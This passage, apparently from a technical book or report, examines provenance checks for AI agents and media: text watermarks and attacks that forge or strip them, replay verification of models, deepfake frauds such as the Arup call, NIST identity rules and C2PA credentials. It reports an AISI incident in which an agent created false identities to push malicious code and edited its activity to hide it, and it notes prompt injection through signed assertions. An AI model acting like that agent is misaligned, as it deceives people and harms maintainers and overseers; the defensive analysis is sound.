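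A method with 85% accuracy still assigns about one token in seven to the wrong agent. These errors matter when someone uses the result to find out which agent caused a failure. In a test on failed runs with all agent names removed, three standard methods for finding the responsible agent were right in 0% to 4.2% of cases. With the recovered names, they were right in 21.5% to 24.5%. On the intact logs, they were right in only 33% to 54%, so much of the difficulty is in judging blame rather than recovering names.

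Editing weakens the signal. In a group of four agents, cutting a quarter of the text lowered token accuracy by 0.6%. Translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by 2.4%, and into Chinese and back by 5.3%. Replacing 10% of the passages with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6%. In these tests, the researchers told the program where each agent's passages began and ended, which an auditor would not know. None of the edits was meant to remove the signal, and Nian and colleagues make no claims about deliberate removal or forgery.

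### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A simpler scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, shows how strong such evidence is. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed boost to the scores of the green tokens, as *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) describes. Let γ be the green list's share of the vocabulary. Someone who writes without the key will hit green tokens at about that rate. If a text has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the usual test is:

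```
z = (g - γT) / sqrt(Tγ(1-γ))
```

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For a report of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and 130 green tokens:

```
expected green tokens    0.5 x 200                =  100
chance fluctuation       sqrt(200 x 0.5 x 0.5)    =  7.07
z                        (130 - 100) / 7.07       =  4.2
```

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach this value. That is convincing evidence when testing one suspicious report, but a company that tested a million unmarked documents would still get about eleven false alarms.

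The true number would probably be higher, because the formula assumes that tokens are independent and real text repeats itself. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found more false alarms than the theory predicts in texts of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows that an exact test is possible if the software decides each token's colour independently rather than fixing the length of the green list.

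### Short, edited and predictable text

In the 200-token report, 65% of the tokens are green. A 20-token message with the same share has 13 green tokens and a z-score of 1.3, which unmarked text would reach about one time in eleven. A ten-token message has a z-score of 3.2 even if every token is green. A message such as "The account belongs to the supplier" is too short for a watermark to identify its author.

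If someone rewrites the second half of the long report, the first half keeps about 65 green tokens and the new half has about 50 by chance, for a total of 115 and a z-score of 2.1. Scattered changes can weaken the watermark more per word changed. Each green list depends on the preceding tokens, so replacing one word can also change the colour of the next.

Predictable text barely carries a watermark signal. Suppose the boost is 2, which multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4. If a green and a red word each have a 50% chance, the boost raises the green word's chance to 88%. If a red word has a 99.9% chance, the boost only lowers it to 99.3%. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) confirms that the test has less power on predictable text. For the same reason, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which checks from outside whether a model has a watermark,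 needs questions where no answer is much more likely than the others.

An account number copied from an invoice is completely predictable, and a watermark can't alter its digits without making the copy wrong. The account number therefore carries the least evidence of who wrote it, even though it is the most valuable part of a payment order.

### Framing another agent

Suppose the marked report contains the sentence "We could not confirm that the account belongs to the supplier," and someone deletes "not". If each green list depends only on the token before it, this removes at most two green tokens, and z falls from 4.2 to no lower than 4.0. The detector still attributes the report to the vetting agent, which now appears to have confirmed the account. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) calls this a piggyback attack. It also cites a second kind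 of attack, in which an attacker works out the green and red lists and writes new text with another party's mark.

In a group of agents, framing can be even easier. An agent that copies a paragraph from a peer also copies the peer's signal, even if no deception is intended. The auditor in Nian and colleagues' scheme could also frame an agent, because the keys that detect the signals also create them. Anyone who steals the register could likewise write text in the name of any agent on it. The public keys that check digital signatures could not be used this way.

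*DualGuard* (2025) proposes a defence that embeds two signals in text, which agree when the text is harmless but diverge when someone adds harmful content. However, a false bank detail in a polite report is harder to recognise as harmful than an insult.

### Running the model again

If the company has the prompt and access to the same model, it can repeat the run and compare the results. Zhou tested how well this identifies a model by repeatedly giving 100 prompts to nine models from seven providers, with settings chosen to minimise randomness. Zhou made 15,120 comparisons, mainly measuring the share of character positions at which two answers agree.

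Two answers from the same model agreed at 53.8% of positions on average, and answers from different models at 11.4%. The averages are far apart, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Agreement with its own earlier answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.9% |

The measure exaggerates small differences. If one answer begins with "The account" and the other with "This account", every later character moves by one position and few of them line up. Comparing the words that two answers share, regardless of position, gave 71.0% for the same model and 32.1% for different ones.

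The best cut-off for the character measure was 14.6%. At that cut-off, the share of honest reruns that failed and the share of substitutions that passed added up to about 43%, so a single answer is poor evidence of which model produced it. Zhou suggests a limit of only 10% for prose. Different models averaged 11.4%, so many substitutions could pass.

More checks help against a substitute that often behaves differently. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen checks without a failure, Zhou calculates the largest share ε of prompts on which it could still fail, at 99% confidence:

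```
ε  =  1 - 0.01^(1/n)          n = 50:   ε = 8.8%
                              n = 500:  ε = 0.9%
```

But a genuine model must also pass every check, and if each rerun succeeds 95% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of passing 50 in a row. A backdoor that acts on one invoice in a thousand would also stay well within either limit. In a separate experiment, Zhou planted backdoors in three open models by fine-tuning them, and replay detected about 99% of the altered models. Fine-tuning had also changed the models' ordinary answers, so an attacker who preserved those answers would be harder to catch.

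Replay also depends on an accurate record of the input. Zhou has the sender sign each message so that a dishonest agent cannot invent a prompt to match its output. If the mail-reading agent's run cannot be repeated, replaying the bookkeeping agent shows only that it correctly handled the record it received, not that the record came from the declared model.

### Why the same model gives different answers

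Computers round numbers as they calculate, so `(a + b) + c` can differ slightly from `a + (b + c)`. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. These tiny differences occasionally change which token scores highest, and every later token may then change too. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

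Their method, Token-DiFR, stops one such difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. The verifier doesn't let the model write a new answer. It gives the model the provider's text and asks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next after exactly those words. It also uses the provider's seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. With the same seed, both sides add the same random noise to the scores:

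```
verifier's token  =  token with the highest (score + temperature x noise)
difference        =  verifier's highest total - total of provider's token
```

The difference is zero if the tokens match, and small if rounding changed a close choice between tokens. Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Models are often stored with only 4 bits per parameter, which makes them cheaper to run but less exact. The method distinguished such models from the full version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler shortcuts took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and the standard score sometimes missed the smallest shortcuts when the hardware was mixed.

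The check takes one pass through the finished text, which is usually several times faster than generating it. But the verifier needs the model's parameters, the seed and the provider's exact method for choosing tokens. Customers have the parameters only for open models, so only the provider can check a closed one. A customer without the seed can request answers generated without randomness and check those, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests.

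A faster variant compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model. These records prove only that the model processed the text, so a host can edit the text or write its own, run the real model over it and submit the resulting record undetected.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can establish | Whom it works against | What one has to trust | Cost |
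|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Which program ran, or what passed through a proxy | The host | Hardware maker; with a proxy, also the model provider | Up to about 1.3 times the normal time |
| Succinct proof | This computation produced this output | The host and the provider | The cryptography | Minutes to days for a language model |
| Notarized connection | This server gave this reply to this request | The host | The notary and the provider | 1.2 to 1.8 times the normal time at first, up to 7.9 times by message 32 |
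| In-text signal | Which registered agent probably wrote a passage | No determined attacker; useful when logs are lost | All the agents and the holder of the keys | Little extra computing, but 13% to 18% of tokens misattributed |
| Replay with Token-DiFR | The output fits the declared model and settings | A host or provider that cuts corners | The recorded input and the verifier's copy of the model | One pass through the text |

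If the vetting service rents a closed model, a notarized connection is the most practical choice for its report. If the service runs an open model, the company could accept a hardware attestation or check a sample of reports with Token-DiFR. An in-text signal would help mainly with a detached paragraph of unknown origin, and only as a lead for further investigation.

None of these methods shows that the report is correct. If the vetting agent reads a letter forged to look like it came from the supplier's bank, the declared model may conclude that the thief's account is genuine, and a notary can still confirm every byte of its answer. A rerun on the same letter would probably repeat the mistake and count as a match.

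## The Arup video call and authentication by face and voice

Phone and video calls usually lack the signature, notarized record or watermark that a written report can carry, so the person who answers relies on recognising a colleague's face or voice. In January 2024, fraudsters imitated both on a video call and obtained about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm.

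### Fifteen transfers in one week

In the middle of that month, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. According to the South China Morning Post, the message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction. The employee had doubts, but he then joined a video conference in which every other participant was fake. China Daily (2024) reports that his suspicions waned when he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

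The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports the employee's recollection that the supposed chief financial officer spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. According to Business Insider India, he contacted head office after about a week and learned that the transaction did not exist. Police superintendent Baron Chan said that the fraudsters had found YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated and used deepfake technology (AI that imitates a particular person) to copy their voices (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

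Accounts differ on whether the fakes could hold a conversation. In a written reply to Hong Kong's legislature, the Secretary for Security described the call as a "pre-recorded video conference", according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. China Daily's August 2024 article also says the video was pre-recorded, and adds that the fraudsters sent later instructions by instant message. But an earlier article, China Daily's *Fraud makes use of AI technology to steal $25.5 million* (2024), says the employee interacted with the fake executives, and Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026) says they answered his questions. The pre-recorded account is better supported because it comes from the official reply. If it is right, one unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

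The culprits are also unknown. Lupa.cz wrote in 2026 that, according to available information, the police had still not identified them.

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, says the fraudsters compromised no systems. They did not need to, because the employee could already move the money. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Greig prefers the term "technology-enhanced social engineering". The employee was right to distrust the written message, but the call persuaded him to ignore his suspicion because he assumed nobody could easily fake a colleague's live face and voice.

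He may also have thought the call confirmed the message through a second channel, but the same people had sent the message and arranged the call, so the confirmation was not independent. The extra colleagues on the call added no evidence either, just as the agents Doug and Mira added none by agreeing with each other.

### Cases and losses since Arup

*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes charges that US prosecutors in New York brought against three people over a more recent scheme. A caller who sounds like the chief executive tells an employee about a confidential deal and says that the firm's lawyers will be in touch. The "lawyer" then calls with bank details. The US Attorney puts the total at about $129 million between 2024 and 2026, including nearly $5 million from a hospital system in Missouri and a reported $11.5 million from a British technology company. A court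 has yet to test these allegations, and lawyers for one of the accused deny them. The $129 million covers one alleged group, so it is weak evidence of overall losses.

Other figures on deepfake scams conflict. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* records that in June 2024 a legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold yearly increase in such scams. The Secretary for Security replied with a count of three cases since the previous year. Police can count only the frauds that victims report and recognise as deepfakes, while the study may have included failed attempts. Mondaq's *Beyond Deepfakes* (2026), a commentary on business risk, judges that the expected wave of attacks "hasn't quite broken" and that criminal groups are expanding selectively.

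Imitating an official can cause harm even when no victim sends money. In January 2024, Democratic voters, estimated to number in the tens of thousands, received an automated call in a fake version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio received $150 for it, and the political consultant behind the calls later received a $6 million fine.

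### What listeners can and cannot hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the commercial cloning service used for the Biden call. They cloned the voices of 220 people, each from recordings of just two prompts. In the first of two experiments, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both:

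| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |

The listeners were good at telling people apart, but the clones still fooled them most of the time. Nobody had told the listeners that some voices might be artificial, just as nobody warns an employee who picks up an ordinary call.

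A second group of 300 listeners knew about the clones and judged whether each clip was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices (guessing would give 50%). They did better with longer and unscripted clips. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, so a long conversation might offer more clues.

The listeners did not know the speakers, but there is only weak evidence that people do better with a familiar voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly identified it as a clone only 37% of the time. It also reports that many studies find accuracy of 60% to 80%, and that a computing background does not help.

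Artificial voices may be even harder to recognize in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants heard 10- to 15-second clips from the openings of such calls and did worse than chance at identifying the artificial voices, even though these came from an ordinary text-to-speech system and did not imitate a specific person. The exact result deserves little weight because the sample was small and the clips were short.

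Results are mixed on whether training helps people detect deepfakes. Some earlier work found that practice sessions improved detection, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their answers.

Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people could not distinguish real portraits from generated ones. For video, accuracy ranges from slightly better than chance to 80% or more. The higher figure is for political speeches, where the speakers are famous and viewers know how they talk.

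### Why most alarms from a good detector are false

Software might detect fakes better than people do, but Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools analyse recordings instead of live calls. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that people and machine detectors have overlapping weaknesses, so a person who reviews a detector's decisions may miss some of the same fakes.

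Even a detector that works live and rarely makes mistakes has a problem if fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of fake calls (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. These are assumed figures, chosen to be generous. If one call in 1,000 is fake, then 100,000 calls divide up like this:

```
              fake calls    real calls
total                100        99,900
alarm                 95         4,995
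no alarm               5        94,905

share of alarms that are correct  =  95 / (95 + 4,995)  =  1.9%
```

About 98% of the alarms are therefore false. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of fake calls (the base rate), the chance that a flagged call is fake is:

```
s·b / (s·b + f·(1 - b))
```

Employees who find 50 false alarms for every real one will probably stop taking them seriously. The developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct at this base rate. Unaided listeners with the accuracy measured in the second voice experiment would be correct in only about one of every 540 suspicions.

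A company can improve these odds by running the detector only on calls that ask for money to go to a new account. If one in ten of those calls is fake, 68% of the alarms are correct. But the company could then phone back every such caller instead of using the detector.

In the example, only one unflagged call in about 19,000 is fake, but this figure assumes that attackers use the same fakes that the developer tested. An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep producing clones until one passes, so the true share of fakes among unflagged calls could be higher.

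### Video that bypasses the camera

Banks and government offices often let people open an account remotely by showing an identity document and their face to a camera. An attacker might hold up a photograph or wear a mask, which is called a presentation attack. Liveness checks look for signs of this, such as a flat surface. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds false video into the data stream behind the camera, for example with a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real one. According to Security Magazine, liveness checks work when a user faces an actual camera, but not all input comes from one.

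NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, addresses both attacks. NIST wrote the guidelines for online identity services that US federal agencies use. For remote identity checks, a provider must:

- use technical means to detect virtual cameras, device emulators and phones with disabled protections;
- analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, test that analysis on known fakes and genuine material, and disclose how many fakes it missed if a client asks;
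- train the staff who conduct video interviews to notice delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone;
- include random requests in these interviews, such as moving an object between the camera and the face.

NIST recommends, but does not require, that people review the automated decisions and that the system authenticate the camera. It concedes that all types of remote identity proofing are vulnerable in some way, and that live capture and liveness checks cannot stop every such attack.

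The rules on forged media require providers to measure their miss rate but set no limit on it. For presentation attacks, the system must accept fewer than 7% in testing. An attacker with a 7% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would still get through at least once about 30% of the time.

NIST forbids voice comparison for logging in to an existing account. It allows a face or fingerprint only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone that holds a private key. One reason is that biometric features are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face. Another is that the published error rates describe impostors who don't try to imitate the account's owner, so they don't show how well a system resists someone using a cloned face or voice.

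None of these rules would have applied to Arup's call, which was a conversation between supposed colleagues and not a login.

### When an agent asks a person for approval

Agent systems often leave doubtful cases to a person. In the invoice example, software like CaMeL or FIDES would refuse to pay an account number that came from an email and would notify the finance manager. If she can reply by phone or video, a thief can imitate her voice and approve the payment before she responds. A program that accepts this approval will make the payment that its label check refused. Approval by chat has the same flaw because a display name can be copied, as the Ash case showed.

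Instead of targeting the agent, the thief could call the manager and use a cloned voice of the supplier's accountant to confirm the new bank details. The manager's approval would then be genuine but based on false information.

The system should therefore treat an approval as data with its own origin. An approval that arrives as speech, video or unsigned text is untrusted, so it cannot make an untrusted account number trusted.

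An agent can also deceive people with false identities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious run, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

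AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty task description also implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, but the behaviour occurred in runs without this fault too. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent treated the situation as fictional, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The details come from AISI, which plans an outside review by the evaluation group METR. According to Scientific American, AISI declined interview requests.

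The false identities were online accounts with no cloned face or voice, but they could still make it seem that several people agreed, as the extra faces did on Arup's call. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Call-backs and code words

A call to a known number would probably have saved Arup's money, because the employee discovered the fraud as soon as he contacted head office. The number has to come from a source that predates the suspicious message. If a thief has already used a forged invoice to change the supplier's phone number in the vendor file, the call will reach the thief.

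An attacker can also steal a phone number by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card, and NIST recommends checking for recent moves. Codes sent over the phone network are the only login method that NIST currently classes as restricted, so an organisation that uses them must accept the risk and offer an alternative.

The investor education body IFEC (2025) passes on advice from the Hong Kong police, which includes agreeing on a secret code word, asking a caller to make certain gestures and verifying money transfers through several channels. Asking for gestures would expose a recording but perhaps not a live imitation. A code word works against both until someone says it to an impostor, who can then use it on the next call.

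### Passkeys and signed approvals

Passkeys avoid this problem because the secret key never leaves the user's devices or the service that synchronises them. When a user registers with a website, her device creates a pair of keys for that site's domain name. At each login, the website sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it with the secret key. A fake website has a different domain name, so the device will not use the key there, however convincing the page looks. A six-digit code lacks this protection because a user can type it into the fake site, which passes it on to the real one.

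However, a passkey proves the user's identity to a service, and Arup's employee needed proof of who else was on the call. The company could have required every participant to log in with a company passkey and had the meeting software mark outsiders. He would still have had to refuse instructions from any meeting held outside that system.

For payments, it is safer to separate the approval from the conversation, as AP2 does with its mandates. The payment software sends the request to the manager's registered device for her to sign:

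```
request     5523, from payment agent
amount      €4,800
account     ...4471, first seen in email attachment
approver    finance manager
expires     10 minutes after request
signature   made with the key on her registered device
```

The agent then does not need to recognise her, and a cloned voice cannot produce the signature. The line about the email attachment also gives her a reason to hesitate.

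A signature would not have helped if Arup's employee had been the only signatory, since he believed the transaction was genuine. A second signatory would have helped only if the payment software had contacted that person independently of the meeting. Fraudsters demand secrecy to prevent this contact, so the software should not allow an exception for confidential deals.

### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential is a proposed way to show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who that person is. An issuer checks each applicant and gives her a single credential. She can then prove to a website that she holds one, and the website can limit each holder to one account. The methods resemble the private certificate proofs described earlier for agents.

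Such a limit would have made it harder for the agent in AISI's test to pose as several people. It would not have protected Arup, because the fraudsters were presumably people and could have held valid credentials. A holder can also lend or sell a credential to someone who uses it to run an agent. The credential shows that a person once passed a check, and a website still has to decide whether to give any weight to one anonymous person's support for a piece of code.

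### Replacing a lost key

All these credentials need a recovery procedure in case people lose them, and an attacker can target that procedure instead of the key. For accounts at the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST allows three ways to recover access: two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator the user still has, or a repeat of the identity check. If the original check was remote, the repeat may be too. An attacker who cannot forge the finance manager's signature could then try to pass that check with a forged face and register his own key.

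NIST requires the provider to notify the account's owner after every recovery. This helps if she reads the message before the attacker acts, but one who controls her mailbox may be able to hide it. A company can gain time by blocking payment approvals from any newly registered key for a few days, and by requiring employees with payment rights to replace lost keys in person.

Help desks need the same rule. If an employee, or an agent that answers the phone, can reset the manager's key because the caller sounds like her, the company is again authenticating her by voice.

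An issuer of personhood credentials must also cancel the old credential when it issues a replacement, or a person could collect several by repeatedly reporting a loss. To do that, the issuer must recognise returning applicants, so it has to keep some record of who has already received a credential, such as a face scan. That record may undermine the privacy the credential is supposed to protect.

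## Content Credentials and the Nikon certificate revocation

A live call usually leaves nothing to check afterwards, but a camera can sign a photograph as it saves the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open format for such signed records, which it calls Content Credentials. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can attach them to images, video, audio and documents. In September 2025, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued for the feature.

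### What the signature covers

C2PA's technical name for a Content Credential is "manifest". A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when a camera took the picture, what an editor changed, or whether AI generated it. C2PA defines a set of assertions and lets others add their own.

One assertion holds a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to those exact bytes. The hash leaves out the part of the file that stores the manifest, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. The camera or program then writes a claim containing its own name and a hash of every assertion. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* has separate lists for assertions that the program created and those it gathered from elsewhere, so a reader can treat a camera's clock reading differently from a caption that someone supplied.

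Finally, the program signs the claim. The signature covers the rest indirectly:

```
signature  →  claim  →  hash of each assertion  →  hash of the file
```

If someone changes a pixel, the file's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the assertion. Replacing the recorded hash changes the assertion, which then no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim to match makes the signature fail.

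The signer's certificate is an X.509 certificate, the type that also secures websites. An authority signs the camera's certificate, a higher authority may sign that authority's certificate, and the checking program follows this chain until it reaches an authority it trusts. C2PA (2025) dates its official list of trusted authorities to January 2024. The certificate identifies the device or program that signed, not the photographer. People who want their own names in the record can use an extension to the format.

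### From a warehouse to an insurer's agent

Suppose a warehouse worker photographs a crushed pallet with a camera that supports C2PA. She crops and brightens the picture in an editing program that also supports it, then sends it to an insurer whose agent decides small claims. The file contains two manifests, here in simplified form:

```
MANIFEST 1, from the camera
  created       3 November, 10:12
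  file hash     hash of the original picture
  signature     made with the camera's key

MANIFEST 2, from the editing program
  actions       cropped, brightened
  ingredient    original picture, with manifest 1
                (valid when the program opened it)
  file hash     hash of the edited picture
  signature     made with the editing program's key
```

The editing program adds a new manifest because the first one matches only the uncropped picture. C2PA calls the newest manifest the active manifest and the earlier picture an ingredient. A collage would have several ingredients, each of which could have its own ingredients.

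Before the agent relies on the picture, its software should do the following:

1. Recalculate the hash of the file and compare it with the one in manifest 2.
2. Check the assertions against the claim, and the claim against the editing program's signature.
3. Follow the editing program's certificate to the trust list and find out whether the issuer has revoked it.
4. Check the signature and certificate in manifest 1.
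5. Read the editing program's record of how the original picture fared when it was opened.

At the last step, the insurer does not have the original picture, so its software cannot recalculate that picture's hash. The insurer has to rely on the editing program's record of its check or ask the worker for the original file.

An edit can also go unrecorded. If the worker crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the new manifest may not mention the crop. C2PA's explainer says that whoever signs the new manifest implicitly vouches for the crop as well.

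If every check succeeds, the insurer knows which kind of device signed the original and what the editing program recorded, but not whether the photo shows the insured pallet, who crushed it, or what the crop removed. C2PA states that its credentials establish whether provenance information is well formed, untampered and from a trusted signer, and leaves readers to judge whether that information is true.

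An agent's model may receive only the pixels, often after resizing, so the surrounding software has to check the original file first and pass the result to the model as an origin label. Someone could also write a prompt injection into a custom assertion and sign it correctly, so the software should pass the model only the fields it needs and treat their contents as untrusted.

### How the Nikon camera signed a foreign image

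Nikon introduced its Authenticity Service on the Z6III, its first product with the feature, and aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work. Nikon's statements and the press reports that quote them give this sequence for 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Nikon releases firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, which adds C2PA signing |
| 4 September | Nikon confirms a technical issue in the provenance function |
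| 5 September | Nikon publishes a notice that it has suspended the service |
| Shortly before 22 September | Nikon emails registered users that it will stop issuing certificates |

The first public notice did not identify the fault, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) linked it to a demonstration by Adam Horshack, a photographer who had found that the camera could combine signed and unsigned photos into one authenticated image.

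Horshack used the Z6III's multiple-exposure function, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. This function merges several frames into one picture, and one of them can be an existing file from another camera. If the new frame is black, the merged picture looks like the existing one. The Z6III then signed the result as a photo it had taken. In Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack explains that he bypassed the cryptography without breaking it, through a camera feature Nikon had not secured against this.

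The signature was therefore genuine, but the record was misleading. C2PA's format could have described the older frame as an ingredient without credentials, but the camera's software left it out. A verifier can check only what the software signed, so it could not use the signature to detect the omission.

Nikon could fix this by refusing to sign multiple exposures that contain unsigned frames. That would not stop someone from photographing a fake picture displayed on a good screen. The camera would correctly sign the photograph because it had really taken it, and the insurer could still pay for a pallet that never existed.

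### Honest pictures lose their credentials too

Nikon said in its email that it would suspend issuing new certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon confirmed it would revoke all certificates issued so far. Credentials that relied on those certificates then no longer counted as proof of a picture's provenance. According to Nikon's camera manual, users also cannot view a picture's provenance information once its certificate is invalid.

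If a thief copies one camera's key, the manufacturer can revoke that camera's certificate alone, but a fault in the shared software affects every camera. Nikon could not tell from the signatures which pictures were authentic, so revoking the certificates discredited all the pictures.

C2PA's security guidance relies on trusted time-stamps to establish when a signature was made, which can let a verifier accept one that predates a revocation. If a thief stole a key in June, pictures signed in May could remain valid. On the Z6III, though, the fault was present from the day the feature launched, so an early date did not make a picture more reliable.

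Revocation also works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) says some validators skip this check by default, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified images. An insurer's agent that uses such a validator would accept them too.

Editing can hide the problem further. If someone opened a falsified Nikon picture in an editing program before the revocation, the new manifest would record the camera's credential as valid. Nikon's revocation does not affect the editing program's certificate, so an agent that checks only the active manifest would find a valid signature and that outdated record. The agent has to check the camera's certificate again, however recent the edit.

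A photographer with authentic pictures can still offer other evidence, such as the original files, other shots of the same scene or witnesses. A newspaper may have staff to weigh that evidence. An automated claims process probably needs a rule that sends pictures with revoked credentials to a person instead of rejecting them.

### What happens when a platform removes the record

A manifest is usually stored inside the file, and anyone can delete it. Software may also delete it unintentionally, for instance when a platform shrinks an uploaded picture and saves only the pixels. If the platform keeps the manifest but compresses the picture again, the hash in the manifest no longer matches the picture. To preserve a usable record, the platform would have to add its own manifest that lists the uploaded picture as an ingredient.

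In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to open. Such a label can help a human viewer, but an agent needs the signed record in the copy it downloads.

C2PA addresses this by keeping another copy of the manifest online and finding it through a soft binding. The binding can be an invisible watermark that contains an identifier, or it can be a fingerprint, which is a short value calculated from how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays similar after compression or resizing.

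Because of that tolerance, the fingerprint may still retrieve the original record after a fraudster deletes the manifest and paints a second crushed pallet into the worker's photograph. That record is genuine but describes the unaltered picture. The file hash would not match, but harmless compression also changes the hash, so the agent would have to obtain the original picture and compare the two.

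### Invisible marks in images and sound

A watermark in the content itself can survive the loss of the manifest. The simplest kind for images uses a secret pattern of +1 and −1, one value for each pixel. The generator adds the pattern to the brightness values at a strength *a* too faint to see. To detect it, the software multiplies each brightness value, after subtracting the average brightness, by the pattern's value at that pixel and averages the results. An unmarked picture gives an average close to zero, and a marked one gives about *a*. If the brightness values vary by σ and the picture has *N* pixels, the strength of the evidence is roughly:

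```
z  =  a x sqrt(N) / σ

a = 1, σ = 30:    250,000 pixels    z = 16.7
                   62,500 pixels    z =  8.3
                    2,500 pixels    z =  1.7
```

Cropping away three quarters of the picture therefore leaves strong evidence, but a crop that keeps only a small detail is inconclusive. The formula assumes that pixels are independent and that the detector has the correct alignment between the pattern and the picture. Rotating or resizing the picture can disrupt that alignment.

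SynthID, Google's watermark, uses two neural networks trained together, one to add the mark and one to detect it. To mark audio, Google converts it into a picture of its frequencies over time, marks the picture, and converts it back into audio. Google designed the image mark to survive filters, colour changes and compression, and the audio mark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. It acknowledges that the image mark is not foolproof against extreme manipulation.

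Deliberate removal is a harder test for watermarks than ordinary handling. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked pictures and had a generative model reconstruct them. The reconstructed pictures looked like the originals but usually lacked the watermark. Against RivaGAN, an especially resistant scheme, the method removed 93% to 99% of watermarks, while conventional attacks removed at most 3%. Audio watermarks have similar weaknesses. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) tested nine schemes against 22 types of attack and found none that withstood them all. These were published research schemes, so the results cannot be carried over to SynthID.

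An attacker can also add a watermark to an authentic file. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) copied watermarks onto real photographs using one watermarked picture and an unrelated image generator, without the secret key. Their attack works on a type of watermark designed to be robust, which a generator places in the random noise from which it builds a picture.

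Someone who wants the insurer to reject the worker's claim could use such an attack to make her photograph look AI-generated. If the file still had a valid camera manifest, it would then contain conflicting evidence. An agent should then hold the claim, because the manifest might come from a flawed camera and the watermark might be forged.

### A missing credential is weak evidence

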